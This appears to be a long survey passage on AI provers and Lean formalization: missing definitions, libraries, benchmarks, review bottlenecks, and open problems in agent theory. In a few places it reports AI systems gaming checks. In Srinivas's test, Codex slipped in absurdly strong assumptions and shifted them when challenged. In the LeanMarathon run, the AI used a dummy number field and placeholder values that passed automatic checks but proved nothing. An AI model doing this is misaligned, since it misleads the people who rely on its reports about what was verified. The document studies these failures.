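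The most recent example comes from sequence prediction, where Vanessa Kosoy is looking for measures of complexity that, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, allow efficient prediction. One of her measures uses programs that build a word by interleaving shorter words, so that `abc`, `AB` and `1234` become `aA1bB2c`. Another uses descriptions that build a word by copying letters at regular intervals from earlier positions. Kosoy has an efficient predictor that makes at most as many mistakes as the size of the smallest copying description, up to a logarithmic factor. No comparable predictor is known for interleaving, so Kosoy asked how much larger a copying description can be than an interleaving program for the same word.

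Mayer (2026) answers the question in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*. For a word of length `n`, the smallest copying description is at most `2n^(1/4)` times as large as the smallest interleaving program, and the exponent 1/4 cannot be improved. Kosoy had proved a bound with exponent 1/3. For some words, the copying predictor's guarantee is therefore much weaker than a good predictor for interleaving needs, though a different predictor might still have a strong enough guarantee.

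AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean formalization, and Mayer checked the main definitions and statements. The formalization covers the paper's own definitions and theorems but only a few of the cited results. It omits Kosoy's bound on the predictor's mistakes, so the link from the complexity measures to prediction has not been formalized. The new theorem is about finite words, graphs and arithmetic progressions, and the proof of the lower bound uses some elementary probability. The theorem needs neither infinite histories nor a universal machine, so it avoids most of the mismatches that a formalization of AIXI would have to resolve.

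## What AI provers do when the library lacks a definition

Mayer's theorem about copying and interleaving needed only a few short definitions, so AI agents could write them and one mathematician could check them. The theories in the earlier sections need many more definitions, most of which build on others. Several groups tested AI provers on research mathematics in 2026, but how much we can learn from their results about missing definitions depends on who wrote the definitions.

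### Evaluation problems on Lean's website

Lean's website has a public collection of problems for AI provers, including theorems that Mathlib lacks. Each problem is a Lean theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. To solve it, a prover must give a complete proof of that statement.

One of the problems is to prove the equivalence of recursive functions and Turing machines. Mathlib defines both, and Morrison's page outlines an informal proof and names the Mathlib theorems that help with the easier direction. ByteDance's Seed Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle solved it on 22 June 2026, and a system called Tau solved it on 1 July.

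Mathlib had no game theory, so Morrison's problem on Nash's theorem on the existence of equilibria includes its own definitions of a strategy profile and a Nash equilibrium. Seed Prover solved it on 25 May, Aleph Prover on 28 May, Aristotle on 29 May and an unnamed model on 2 June. Mathlib also lacked Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, so the provers probably had to prove it or something equally strong.

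These results suggest that provers can supply missing theorems. The evidence from Nash's theorem is weaker than it looks, because Lyu and Li's Lean proof had been public for eight months and a prover could have reused its method. The website lists the solvers and dates, but not the running times, costs, failed attempts or how much people helped.

In both problems, someone else had already chosen the definitions. The players in the Nash problem, for example, are numbered from 0 to `n − 1`. That is convenient for a single theorem, but users of a library built on this definition would have to renumber the players of any game that identifies them differently, and could not describe a game with infinitely many players. Unlike a failed proof, a poor definition may go unnoticed for a long time, because the first theorems about it are still provable. Bei and colleagues concluded from their work on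 EconCSLib that building a reusable library is much more demanding than formalizing an isolated result, since later proofs depend on every choice in the library's definitions.

### Writing definitions and testing them

Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, describe Theo, a system of AI agents that writes missing definitions before it states a theorem. It runs mainly on Claude models and works as follows:

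1. One agent extracts the main theorem from a paper, with everything needed to understand it. Another lists the notions that Mathlib lacks.
2. For each of these notions, an agent lists well-known facts about it. Several agents then write competing Lean definitions and try to prove the facts from them.
3. Theo ranks the definitions by the share of facts proved, by how well they match the paper and by length. If none is good enough, it starts more attempts.
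4. AI judges compare the Lean statement with the original. Some read the Lean code directly, and others read a translation of it back into English. Theo removes the comments from the code first, so that they cannot mislead the judges.

The facts in step 2 serve the same purpose as unit tests. For example, the first section's theorem about optimal actions cannot reveal a reversed inequality in the definition of an optimal action. But if one of the listed facts is that an optimal action stays optimal when its utility rises, no prover could prove it from the reversed definition, because it would be false.

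A failed test doesn't show whether the definition is wrong or the proof is merely hard. Passing is not conclusive either, because an AI model also chose the facts to be proved and may have misunderstood the concept in the same way as when writing the definition.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used Theo to formalize the main theorems of seven papers, and human experts working with them checked the statements. The computation would have cost the amounts below at the list prices for programmers, but the team paid about $1,200 in subscriptions over six months.

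| Subject of the paper | Results assumed as axioms | Cost at list prices |
|---|---|---|
| Communication complexity | 0 | $1,697 |
| A mechanism for locating a facility | 0 | $1,240 |
| Covers of families of sets | 1 | $688 |
| Distinguishing strings from damaged copies | 2 | $2,609 |
| Mixtures of two Gaussian distributions | 3 | $4,527 |
| Unit distances between points in the plane | 2 | $2,481 |
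| Cycle double covers of graphs | 3 | $438 |

Most of the axioms are theorems that the papers cite from earlier work. An AI prover can assume such a theorem without proving it, but Lean will not accept the axiom until someone has defined its terms. Theo wrote eleven definitions for the paper on damaged copies.

For the paper on covers, Theo assumed a bound as an axiom because its published proof depends on a false lemma. Theo found a counterexample to the lemma while formalizing the paper's proof and verified it by computer. The main theorem may still be true. Its printed statement allows any positive whole number `t` but divides by `log t`, so the Lean version excludes `t = 1`, where the logarithm is 0.

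Theo's developers left out some algorithms, citing a limitation of the system. They formalized the theorem that six numerical summaries determine a mixture of two Gaussians, but not the paper's main result, a polynomial-time algorithm for learning the mixture. Formalizing that result would also require the theory of running time, and Mathlib has little of that theory beyond a definition.

### How often a translation keeps its meaning

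In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often their AI system correctly translates theorems into Lean, using 143 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. The system, from November 2026, searches Mathlib and CSLib for each notion in a theorem and writes definitions for those it cannot find.

With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Lean accepted 142 of the 143 translations, but only 88 of those (62% of the total) kept the meaning of the original. With GLM-5.3, Lean accepted 139, and 82 kept the meaning. Lean's acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a translation is right. Claude Code, a general coding agent and the best of the alternatives, produced 42 correct translations with DeepSeek and 58 with GLM.

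Another AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether the meaning was the same, so human experts might get different numbers. The benchmark has its own test, which uses automated proof search to show that a translation is equivalent to a reference version. Chen and colleagues replaced that test because the search can run out of time on a difficult theorem even if the translation is correct.

A separate test measured proving alone, on 248 theorems from two existing Lean projects. The prover received the Lean statement, an informal proof, and the project's own definitions and helper lemmas. Turing Agent with DeepSeek proved 205 of the theorems, or 83%, and Claude Code with the same model proved 215. The success rate was higher than for translation, which suggests that proving is easier than translating once the definitions exist. But the translation test used different theorems, and the helper lemmas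 made these proofs easier.

In *AIProver*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude theorems that a model could have copied. Their test set has 771 theorems from the Mizar library and a textbook on weak theories of arithmetic, none with a public Lean formalization. They counted a theorem as solved if at least one of four attempts was semantically correct. Claude Code solved 41.9% alone and 79.8% with AIProver as a specialized helper, at $1.55 per attempt. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved 34.1% alone and 62.4% with AIProver, at $0.85 per attempt. AIProver running on its own open-weight model solved 36.7%, at $0.32 per attempt.

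These are the developers' own figures. The test also doesn't isolate missing definitions, because Mathlib may already define every term in a theorem that nobody has formalized in Lean. For example, a result about groups from the Mizar library may need no new definitions.

Jana and colleagues cite a much lower figure, 11.2%, from another benchmark, ShadowBench. This is the share of research-level statements whose meaning the best agent preserved, although it produced acceptable Lean code for 61.8%. According to Chen and colleagues, ShadowBench describes each theorem by a set of auxiliary statements, and a translation passes only if it implies all of them and together they imply it. This test is stricter than an AI judge's opinion, so the 11.2% is not directly comparable with the AI-judged 62%.

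### OpenAI's manuscripts and other research results

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had written. Chen and colleagues count 121 problems in theoretical computer science among them, of which 22 lacked complete Lean verification. By that count, OpenAI had complete Lean proofs for the other 99. Chen and colleagues used Turing Agent to work on the unfinished ones and describe three that it completed. OpenAI had left a different amount of work in each:

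- **Random logical formulas.** A formula grows by one random clause at a time until no assignment of truth values satisfies it. The claim is that the variance of this stopping time is at most a constant times `n`, the number of variables. OpenAI's Lean code defined the process and proved a bound of order `n log n`. Turing Agent proved the stronger bound, with 108 auxiliary results.
- **Properties of random hypergraphs.** OpenAI's code contained the definitions, supporting lemmas and a framework for the theorem, but one lemma was unfinished. Turing Agent completed the proof with 27 auxiliary results.
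- **Matrices that detect nonzero formulas.** OpenAI had already proved the main theorem for a different representation of formulas. Turing Agent's contribution was mainly to connect the two representations. The theorem it completed covers number systems such as the rationals, while the manuscript's full result also concerns arithmetic modulo a prime.

An independent Lean kernel checked all three proofs, and an AI reviewer compared them with the informal arguments. The main definitions came from OpenAI's Lean code, so these cases are mostly evidence about proving. Much of the difficulty was in connecting existing pieces. In the hypergraph proof, for instance, one lemma gave a count of all the edges but the next step required a count of only some of them, so Turing Agent had to add a lemma connecting the two.

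Two of the papers Theo formalized were OpenAI manuscripts. For the one on unit distances, Theo wrote 14,831 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib and assumed two published theorems from algebra. Aleph Prover had separately produced a formalization of about 33,000 lines that relied on the same two theorems. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues checked their versions of these theorems against the original publications.

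*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) focuses on keeping a long formalization consistent. One AI agent drafts all the statements, and another compares the target theorems with what people specified before other agents start on the proofs. In three runs without human help, the system formalized seven theorems from two papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős. It proved 258 lemmas and theorems in all, while Aristotle, working as a single agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours. The developers assume that the Lean library already covers the subject, so these results don't show how the system would handle missing definitions.

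Claude's complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is a larger test. According to Jana and colleagues, it took eleven days and six billion output tokens, mathematicians supplied the target statements, and people stayed involved throughout. They also cite an expert review that found Claude was good at repairing individual proofs, but its definitions and the way parts of the code fitted together were poor.

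Those weaknesses do not cast doubt on the theorem itself. Fermat's Last Theorem is about whole numbers and their powers, all of which Mathlib defines. If an intermediate definition is wrong but the proof still reaches the stated theorem, the theorem is true, and the poor definition only makes the code harder to reuse. The same holds for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the first section. But a theorem about AIXI would use the new definitions in its statement, so a mistake in one of them would change what the theorem means.

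### Libraries written with AI

The two libraries called EconCSLib divide the work between people and AI in opposite ways. In the one by Bei and colleagues, a human expert writes the major definitions and statements, and AI is used mainly for proofs. They found AI very effective at short proofs and at updating old proofs after a definition changes, but the definitions it wrote could miss the intended notion or be useless for later work.

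Their library also contains open problems, stated in Lean with `sorry` in place of a proof. One is whether people can always divide indivisible goods so that nobody would prefer another person's share, no matter which single item is removed from it. Mathematicians have proved this for up to three people. A prover can work on the general problem directly, because the library already defines goods, shares and preferences.

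Garg's library is built for speed, with an AI agent that turns a research paper into Lean code and moves definitions that seem useful elsewhere into a shared library. By July 2026 the project had 986,391 lines of Lean and had fully formalized 20 papers, 14 of them by Garg. Each paper uses about a week's quota on a $200-a-month subscription, or roughly $50.

To check a paper, a researcher can read one short file with its definitions and theorem statements, and Lean checks the rest. AI judges also compare the statements with the paper. Garg doesn't try to have people check the shared library this way. The library's probability section alone has 76,470 lines and covers topics including Markov chains and Markov decision processes. Anyone who wants to use those definitions for agent theory would therefore have to review them first.

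Saitou and Noguchi used AI for part of their work on provability logic, though not for their main proofs. One of them would choose a strategy and write the formal statements, then have Claude write the proofs, giving it directions such as which structure to use for an induction. This suits logic well because a proof by induction on formulas often has many routine cases. A paper usually works out a few and omits the rest, but Lean requires all of them. This way, they reorganized their repository and mostly finished formalizing the classification of provability logics in about three weeks of work, which Noguchi considers a substantial gain in speed.

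Saitou and Noguchi also let an AI system formalize a piece of proof theory that they had not yet covered. Goodstein sequences are sequences of numbers defined by a simple rule, and the system produced a Lean proof that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that they all eventually reach zero. The code contains no `sorry` and no extra axioms. But Saitou and Noguchi do not count the proof among their results, because they had not finished checking its definitions and statements and so could not yet say exactly what it proved.

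Machine learning theory has a similar project called AI4SLT, in which people design the proof strategies and AI helps write the Lean code. *VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a library on the statistics of learning from random samples, including bounds on the error of least-squares regression. The formalization revealed assumptions and steps that standard presentations leave implicit.

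*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes turning a whole logic textbook into a Lean library. People first mark the assumptions and small lemmas that the textbook mentions only in passing. AI agents plan how the definitions depend on each other, write the definitions, and then formalize the theorems. A separate program looks for theorems with empty content and functions that just return their input, because Lean can accept both even though they leave out the intended mathematics.

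Missing lemmas are easier to supply, because a lemma about existing notions needs no new definitions. *MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for facts that mathematicians take for granted but Mathlib may lack, states them in Lean and tries to prove them. The system produced 1,506 proofs that Lean accepted and that passed a check for attempts to bypass the proof. Mathlib's maintainers accepted a small selection, so at least those have had outside review.

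Milovanov's package on Kolmogorov complexity grew from the basics to Solomonoff induction in nine months, which is fast for a specialized subject. How much AI contributed is unknown, so this growth does not measure what AI can do.

Another approach is to involve the author of the paper being formalized. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a system that stops and asks the author whenever a statement has more than one reading, and leaves the author every decision that could change the paper's claims. For example, an author could immediately say which order of quantifiers they meant in a theorem about convergence for every policy, while an AI translator can only guess.

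### Tasks inside and outside Mathlib's coverage

None of these projects tested the same system on problems that differed only in whether Mathlib defined the concepts involved, though a few comparisons come close.

Theo solved all 32 problems in a random sample from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems already stated in Lean. At list prices, these problems cost about $29 each, while the seven research papers averaged $1,954 each. Missing definitions account for some of the difference, but research proofs are also longer and harder, and the two tests used different versions of Claude.

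Provers also differ in how they handle definitions that were not in their training data. Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ax-Prover* that developers usually train specialized provers on a fixed version of Mathlib, so the provers do poorly when the library changes. One of these models, released on 30 April 2025, still used a lemma that Mathlib had marked as outdated on 3 March. Ax-Prover instead gives a general language model tools for searching the current library and reading a project's own definitions. It beat the specialized provers by a wide margin on two new sets of problems, one in abstract algebra and one in quantum theory. Ax-Prover's developers chose both sets themselves, but the result suggests that a prover can work with an unfamiliar definition once someone has written it.

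Garg's repository has 20 fully formalized papers and four that are only partly formalized because they need material that neither his library nor any other had. Two need results about computational complexity, one needs Poisson processes and stopping times, and one needs a proof that stochastic subgradient descent, an optimization method, converges. Garg says he is waiting for complexity libraries to mature before he finishes several papers. He chose to stop there and did not report whether his AI agent could have built the missing theory itself.

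## Whether missing infrastructure is the bottleneck

Garg's unfinished papers depend on theory that nobody has formalized, and some people think the same is true of much of mathematics. Buzzard (2026), in *sloplib*, pointed out that AI was solving Erdős's problems in Lean but could not attempt the Langlands program, a vast area of number theory, because Lean lacked the definitions to state its problems. He was also collecting formal statements of recent theorems from a leading journal, and missing definitions were his main obstacle. Barrett and colleagues say that provers in computer science are similarly "bottlenecked by the abstractions available". Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, conclude that AI should formalize whole theories, because nobody can state a theorem in Lean until the surrounding theory has been formalized.

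None of them writes about agents. Applied to agent theory, the argument has four premises:

1. A machine can prove a conjecture only after someone has stated it formally.
2. The definitions needed to state conjectures about agents are missing from Lean, or scattered over packages that do not fit together.
3. Provers would make progress on these conjectures if they had the definitions.
4. Supplying the definitions is slow compared with proving.

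The conclusion needs all four. For example, if an AI system could write good definitions in an afternoon, their absence would hardly matter.

### Stating a conjecture without a library

A proof in Lean needs a formal statement for the kernel to check it against. But stating a conjecture can take much less than a library. A formalizer can assume that an object with the right properties exists and prove the theorem for any such object, as Saitou and Noguchi do when they prove Löb's theorem for any formula that meets the three derivability conditions.

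However, the assumptions may have no examples, or only trivial ones, like the agent with no preferences in the faulty utility theorem. To rule this out, someone has to construct a nontrivial example. For Löb's theorem, that meant building the standard provability predicate inside arithmetic, which was most of the work. Assumptions therefore mostly postpone the need for infrastructure.

Min and colleagues describe a theory as a tower. In geometry, points and lines are at the bottom, then angles and triangles, then notation and lemmas, and finally theorems. The best method they knew of correctly translated 71.4% of the statements at the top, given that people had already formalized everything below. They knew of no method that attempted the lower layers, though that is no longer quite true, since Theo writes missing definitions. Because translation depends on those layers, a high score for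 translating statements is weak evidence that a method can handle a new subject, where the layers may not exist yet.

### How many definitions are missing

The earlier sections support a weaker version of the second premise. Mathlib has Markov kernels, measures on infinite histories and martingales, while Kolmogorov complexity, provability and games are in separate packages. The notions that haven't been defined anywhere often need only short definitions, and only a handful of these notions were missing for the full convergence theorem for AIXI.

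The same may be true of mathematics in general. Buzzard guessed that fewer than 1,000 definitions would be enough to state the big new theorems in every area. Even a small gap can cause problems, because people may fill it in incompatible ways. In the same discussion, Shreyas Srinivas predicted that AI-written libraries would end up with many subtly different definitions of each notion. The game theory packages already have several definitions of a game, so the definitions agent theory needs are better described as scattered than missing.

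### Whether provers could use the definitions

Provers have done well when people gave them definitions, as with Nash's theorem and the games between programs that search for proofs. But in most of these tests, the definitions were in Mathlib or came from experts. Rémy Degenne, who built much of Mathlib's probability theory, asked in Buzzard's discussion how much of this success would carry over to a theorem that depended on several carelessly generated definitions.

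Srinivas had just tried something similar. He asked Codex, running GPT-5.2, to formalize a theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, which says that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement in a network with unlimited delays if even one computer may crash. The definitions and first lemmas went smoothly. Then the AI added absurdly strong assumptions to important lemmas, and when Srinivas objected, it moved them elsewhere or changed the definitions. Buzzard replied that a better AI might fix this. That is plausible, because the experiment took under three hours and used a model that is now old.

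A more serious objection is that some conjectures are hard. The library by Bei and colleagues already states the open problem about dividing indivisible goods, so missing definitions would not explain why provers failed to solve it. Provers have also attempted few open questions about agents. AI agents settled Kosoy's question about copying and interleaving, which is encouraging, but its definitions were short and used only elementary mathematics. This one success doesn't show how well provers would do with a good library of environments, policies and programs.

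### How slow the work is

Judging by past formalizations, library building seems very slow. Min and colleagues note that formalizing the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took 11 years. The Liquid Tensor Experiment had to formalize large parts of a new theory before its target theorem could even be stated in Lean.

AI has made formalization faster. An AI-assisted formalization of a strong form of the prime number theorem took three weeks, while people had needed a year and a half for the ordinary form. Part of that difference is due to Mathlib's complex analysis, which the AI could use. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days is stronger evidence. In February, Buzzard had estimated that it would take several more years before the big theorems in every area could be stated in Lean, or several months if AI wrote and maintained a library with no regard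 for style. The fourth premise was plausible then but is doubtful now, at least as it applies to writing the code.

Choosing a definition can still be slow. Buzzard's test case was a connected reductive group, a kind of group defined by polynomial equations and used constantly in the Langlands program. A formalizer must first decide whether to represent it as a geometric object or an algebraic one, and every later proof depends on the choice. The mathematician Brian Conrad warned him that one tempting definition is wrong over some number systems, and listed several equivalent versions of another notion that the definition needs. A cheap version of Claude chose the algebraic representation and left out the condition that makes a group reductive. Buzzard recalled that his students had needed three attempts to define schemes and three to define group cohomology, because the problems with a definition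 showed up only when it was used.

Agent theory has choices like this too, such as the exact condition for an environment to belong to AIXI's class.

### Infrastructure as a cost

If provers can build what they lack, missing infrastructure adds work to a proof but doesn't prevent it. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes a library based on this idea. AI agents add to it, review it, shorten its proofs and update it when Mathlib changes. Its developers agree that Mathlib lacks the definitions for much research mathematics, and they say Mathlib grows only linearly because of strict human review.

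The best evidence comes from LeanMarathon. One of its targets, a conjecture of Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi, depended on the fact that a function related to the zeta function always increases, which the published proof treats only briefly. Mathlib had neither this fact nor the results about probability distributions behind it. Zhang and colleagues report that over five rounds the system added deeper and deeper missing lemmas until it reached some that it could prove. The whole run cost $189 at list prices.

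Another target theorem needed a random process on infinite paths, which is closer to agent theory. The paper's proof takes about 62 lines, while the Lean version has roughly 84 definitions and lemmas. Of these, 22 are for a construction that the paper covers by remarking that an induction gives the result. Formalizing this theorem and one other cost $624 in total.

The same system failed when a whole theory was missing. The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture uses deep algebraic number theory, little of which is in Mathlib, and LeanMarathon's rules forbid assuming published theorems as axioms. The AI represented a number field, a central object in the proof, by a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. Lean and the system's automatic checks accepted the code, although the code proved nothing about the conjecture. The run then stalled because later steps needed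 an actual number field. Theo avoided this problem by assuming two published theorems, so LeanMarathon's rules caused part of the failure.

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician who took part in Buzzard's discussion, relayed the AI researcher Christian Szegedy's view that AI can recover from getting a definition wrong. Szegedy argues that mathematics is robust because a wrong definition eventually fails to give the theorems people expect from it, and AI can then correct it just as mathematicians do. This works well for groups, about which thousands of theorems are known, but less well for a new definition of an agent that is part of its own environment. Few known results would fail if that definition were wrong, so the error could survive for a long time.

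Infrastructure built for one conjecture may also not reduce the work needed for the next. According to *Lean Census* (2026), AI-generated libraries have longer proofs than human-written ones, and more of their text is in definitions and lemmas that are used only once. One-off proofs by Mathlib's contributors resemble the AI-generated libraries in proof structure but not in these design choices, so the purpose of the code explains only part of the difference. It is still unclear how well such statistics measure quality.

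### Questions without an agreed definition

Some questions in agent foundations have not been stated precisely even on paper, such as Barasz and colleagues' open question about an optimal modal agent.

Another example concerns what an agent would get if it acted differently. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic of the sentence `P`: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." It takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. This looks sensible, because the agent gives up the $10 only after proving that taking it is worse.

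The agent takes the $5 anyway. Suppose that `P` has a proof. The agent then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of `P` is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10 and an "if" sentence counts as true when its condition is false. So if `P` is provable, `P` is true. This reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves `□P → P` and, by Löb's theorem, `P`. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

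Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem. An expert could state and prove the failure in Lean with Saitou and Noguchi's library. The hard part is replacing the logical "if" with a notion of "if the agent took the $10" that stays informative when the agent does not take it. None of the proposed definitions is generally accepted, so a prover has no conjecture to work on.

People agree about the example with the $5 and the $10 but disagree about the general rule. The difficulty with reductive groups is different. Mathematicians agree on which groups are reductive and can prove that the correct definitions are equivalent, so although formalizing a definition takes judgment, there is a way to check whether the result is right.

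Lean might still help with the conceptual work. A researcher could write down a candidate definition and a list of cases like this one, then use a prover to search for a case where the candidate gives the wrong answer. That would be much faster than waiting for a colleague to find the flaw. But the prover wouldn't produce the candidate definition, which seems to be where researchers are stuck.

The conceptual account does not cover the whole field. Kosoy's question and the one about cautious programs that Duclaux and colleagues settled were both precise enough for AI agents to answer. It is unclear how many of the field's important questions are this precise, partly because researchers tend to publish a question only once they can state it.

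### Checking and maintaining what AI writes

Many Lean developers think the bottleneck is review. Buzzard said that people would have to verify important definitions but that this would not take long. Chris Henson, a maintainer of CSLib, disagreed, saying that he spends a lot of effort comparing a definition with the informal version whenever he knows AI was involved. Barrett and colleagues give AI only an advisory role in CSLib, and a person reviews every contribution, including the proofs.

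In *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, Paris (2026) offered Mathlib's community a selection from about 28,800 lines written by AI agents. David Loeffler looked up the transformation law for the Jacobi theta function and found a statement with no proof. The next entry was supposed to be an identity about Fejér kernels, but its formal content was `True`. Paris answered that the repository contained 981 proved results and that the unproved statements were deliberate. Johan Commelin, a Mathlib maintainer who said he was speaking only for himself, replied that such code is too easy to generate and that it is not clear why anyone should spend time reviewing it.

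Few people review contributions to Mathlib. According to undated slides by Michael Rothgang of the University of Bonn, the library has 53 reviewers, of whom 26 can accept contributions. *MathlibPR*, a benchmark built from past proposals to Mathlib, describes review as what has recently limited the library's growth.

People make mistakes in formal statements too. Min and colleagues cite a check of ProofNet, a well-known set of 371 formal statements, that found 118 errors. Automatically comparing a translation with a correct version is also difficult. The strictest test counts two statements as equivalent only if Lean's basic computation rules turn one into the other, and it misses most equivalent pairs. If the comparison may use any theorem, all true statements become equivalent, including `1 + 1 = 2` and Fermat's Last Theorem. Min and colleagues describe a compromise that is correct for 98%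 of the pairs it accepts but recognizes only 48% of the equivalent pairs.

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives an algorithm for finding what a person would have to read to check a formalized theorem. It starts from the theorem's statement and follows every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. It ignores whatever only the proof uses, because the kernel checks that, and skips Mathlib, which it treats as trustworthy. For the main theorem of the Brownian-motion project, this cuts the reading from 227 items to 14. For a project on the security of digital signatures, which consists largely of definitions, the average reduction is only 27%.

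A theorem about AIXI would probably be more like the second case, since its statement needs definitions of programs, environments, a prior and values. But if Mathlib accepted those definitions, reviewers wouldn't need to check them again for every later theorem. The shortages of review and infrastructure are therefore partly the same, because a definition is valuable to the next user when someone competent has already checked it.

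Several projects try to make review cheaper:

- **Checking statements only.** *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) proposes that people confirm that the formal statements match the mathematics and leave the proofs unread.
- **Remembering what people have checked.** *GenLimitLib* (2026) presents a library for a small theoretical field, the study of learners that try to generate new sentences of an unknown language. It stores a fingerprint of every definition and statement that a person has checked. If one changes, only the checks that depend on it have to be repeated.
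- **Asking during the work.** In a test by Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026), in *Lea*, an AI agent formalized a theorem about partitions whose key notions Mathlib lacked. A mathematician sent 28 messages, mostly to approve a definition or a method. The only serious correction came when one agent had proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma.
- **Using AI reviewers.** Tau Ceti and Lean Pool leave review to AI agents. Morrison (2026), in *botbaki*, announced a tool that reviews proposals to Mathlib.
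- **Keeping AI-written code apart.** thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, describes a proposal by Morrison and Commelin for a separate library called "merely true", which would take the pressure off Mathlib.

The first three methods still need a person who knows the subject. Thousands of people know number theory, but in agent foundations few know both the theory and Lean, so the shortage is likely to be worse there, even if each theorem takes only an hour to check.

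### Three kinds of problem

The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different problems.

| Kind of problem | Example | What is missing | Account that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated and covered | An agent's value estimates converge, for a countable class of environments that never stop | A proof | Infrastructure is a cost |
| Stated but uncovered | The same theorem for AIXI's full class, with environments that can stop | Reviewed definitions and links between libraries | Missing infrastructure, and scarce review |
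| Not yet stated | What the agent would get if it took the $10 | An agreed definition | The missing work is conceptual |

The convergence theorem for a countable class uses only notions from Mathlib, so a prover could supply any missing lemmas and nobody would have to review them.

An AI system could probably write the missing definitions for AIXI's full class within days. An expert would then have to check how the definitions handle an environment that stops and whether the prior treats actions as inputs, because a mistake in either would mean that a correct proof proved a different theorem. The four-premise argument is strongest for problems of this kind, provided that "supplying the definitions" includes checking them.

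For the five-and-ten problem, neither a larger library nor more reviewers would help much until someone proposes a definition worth formalizing.

### Informal proof first

An AI system can also write a proof in ordinary mathematical language, which requires no library, so missing infrastructure may delay formal proofs without delaying research. Both papers that LeanMarathon formalized began with AI work in ordinary mathematical language and were formalized afterwards. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved one of the Erdős problems on its own, and output from GPT-5.4 Pro suggested the method for the others.

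This order seems to suit agent theory. An informal prover can use a paper's definitions as they are, even if they belong to four different Lean packages, and can change an awkward definition halfway through. If the conjecture is false or the definition uninteresting, nobody has spent months building a library for it.

The drawback is that someone has to find the errors. Zhang and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind count in which only 6.5% of 200 AI-written solutions to Erdős problems were meaningfully correct. Newer models are better, but a reader still has to check which proofs are correct. Published proofs have gaps too. In one of the two papers, LeanMarathon found a step that used a lower bound at a point where the assumptions did not guarantee it, and repaired the argument by weakening a lemma. Min and colleagues add that formal proofs let many people and AI systems build on each other's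 work without rereading it.

Agent theory is prone to errors that readers miss, such as swapping "for every policy, with probability 1" and "with probability 1, for every policy", or assuming without proof that rewards have a finite sum. An informal proof can show that a conjecture is worth formalizing and which definitions the proof uses. A formalizer can then build and review only those definitions, and leave the rest of the theory until another proof needs it.
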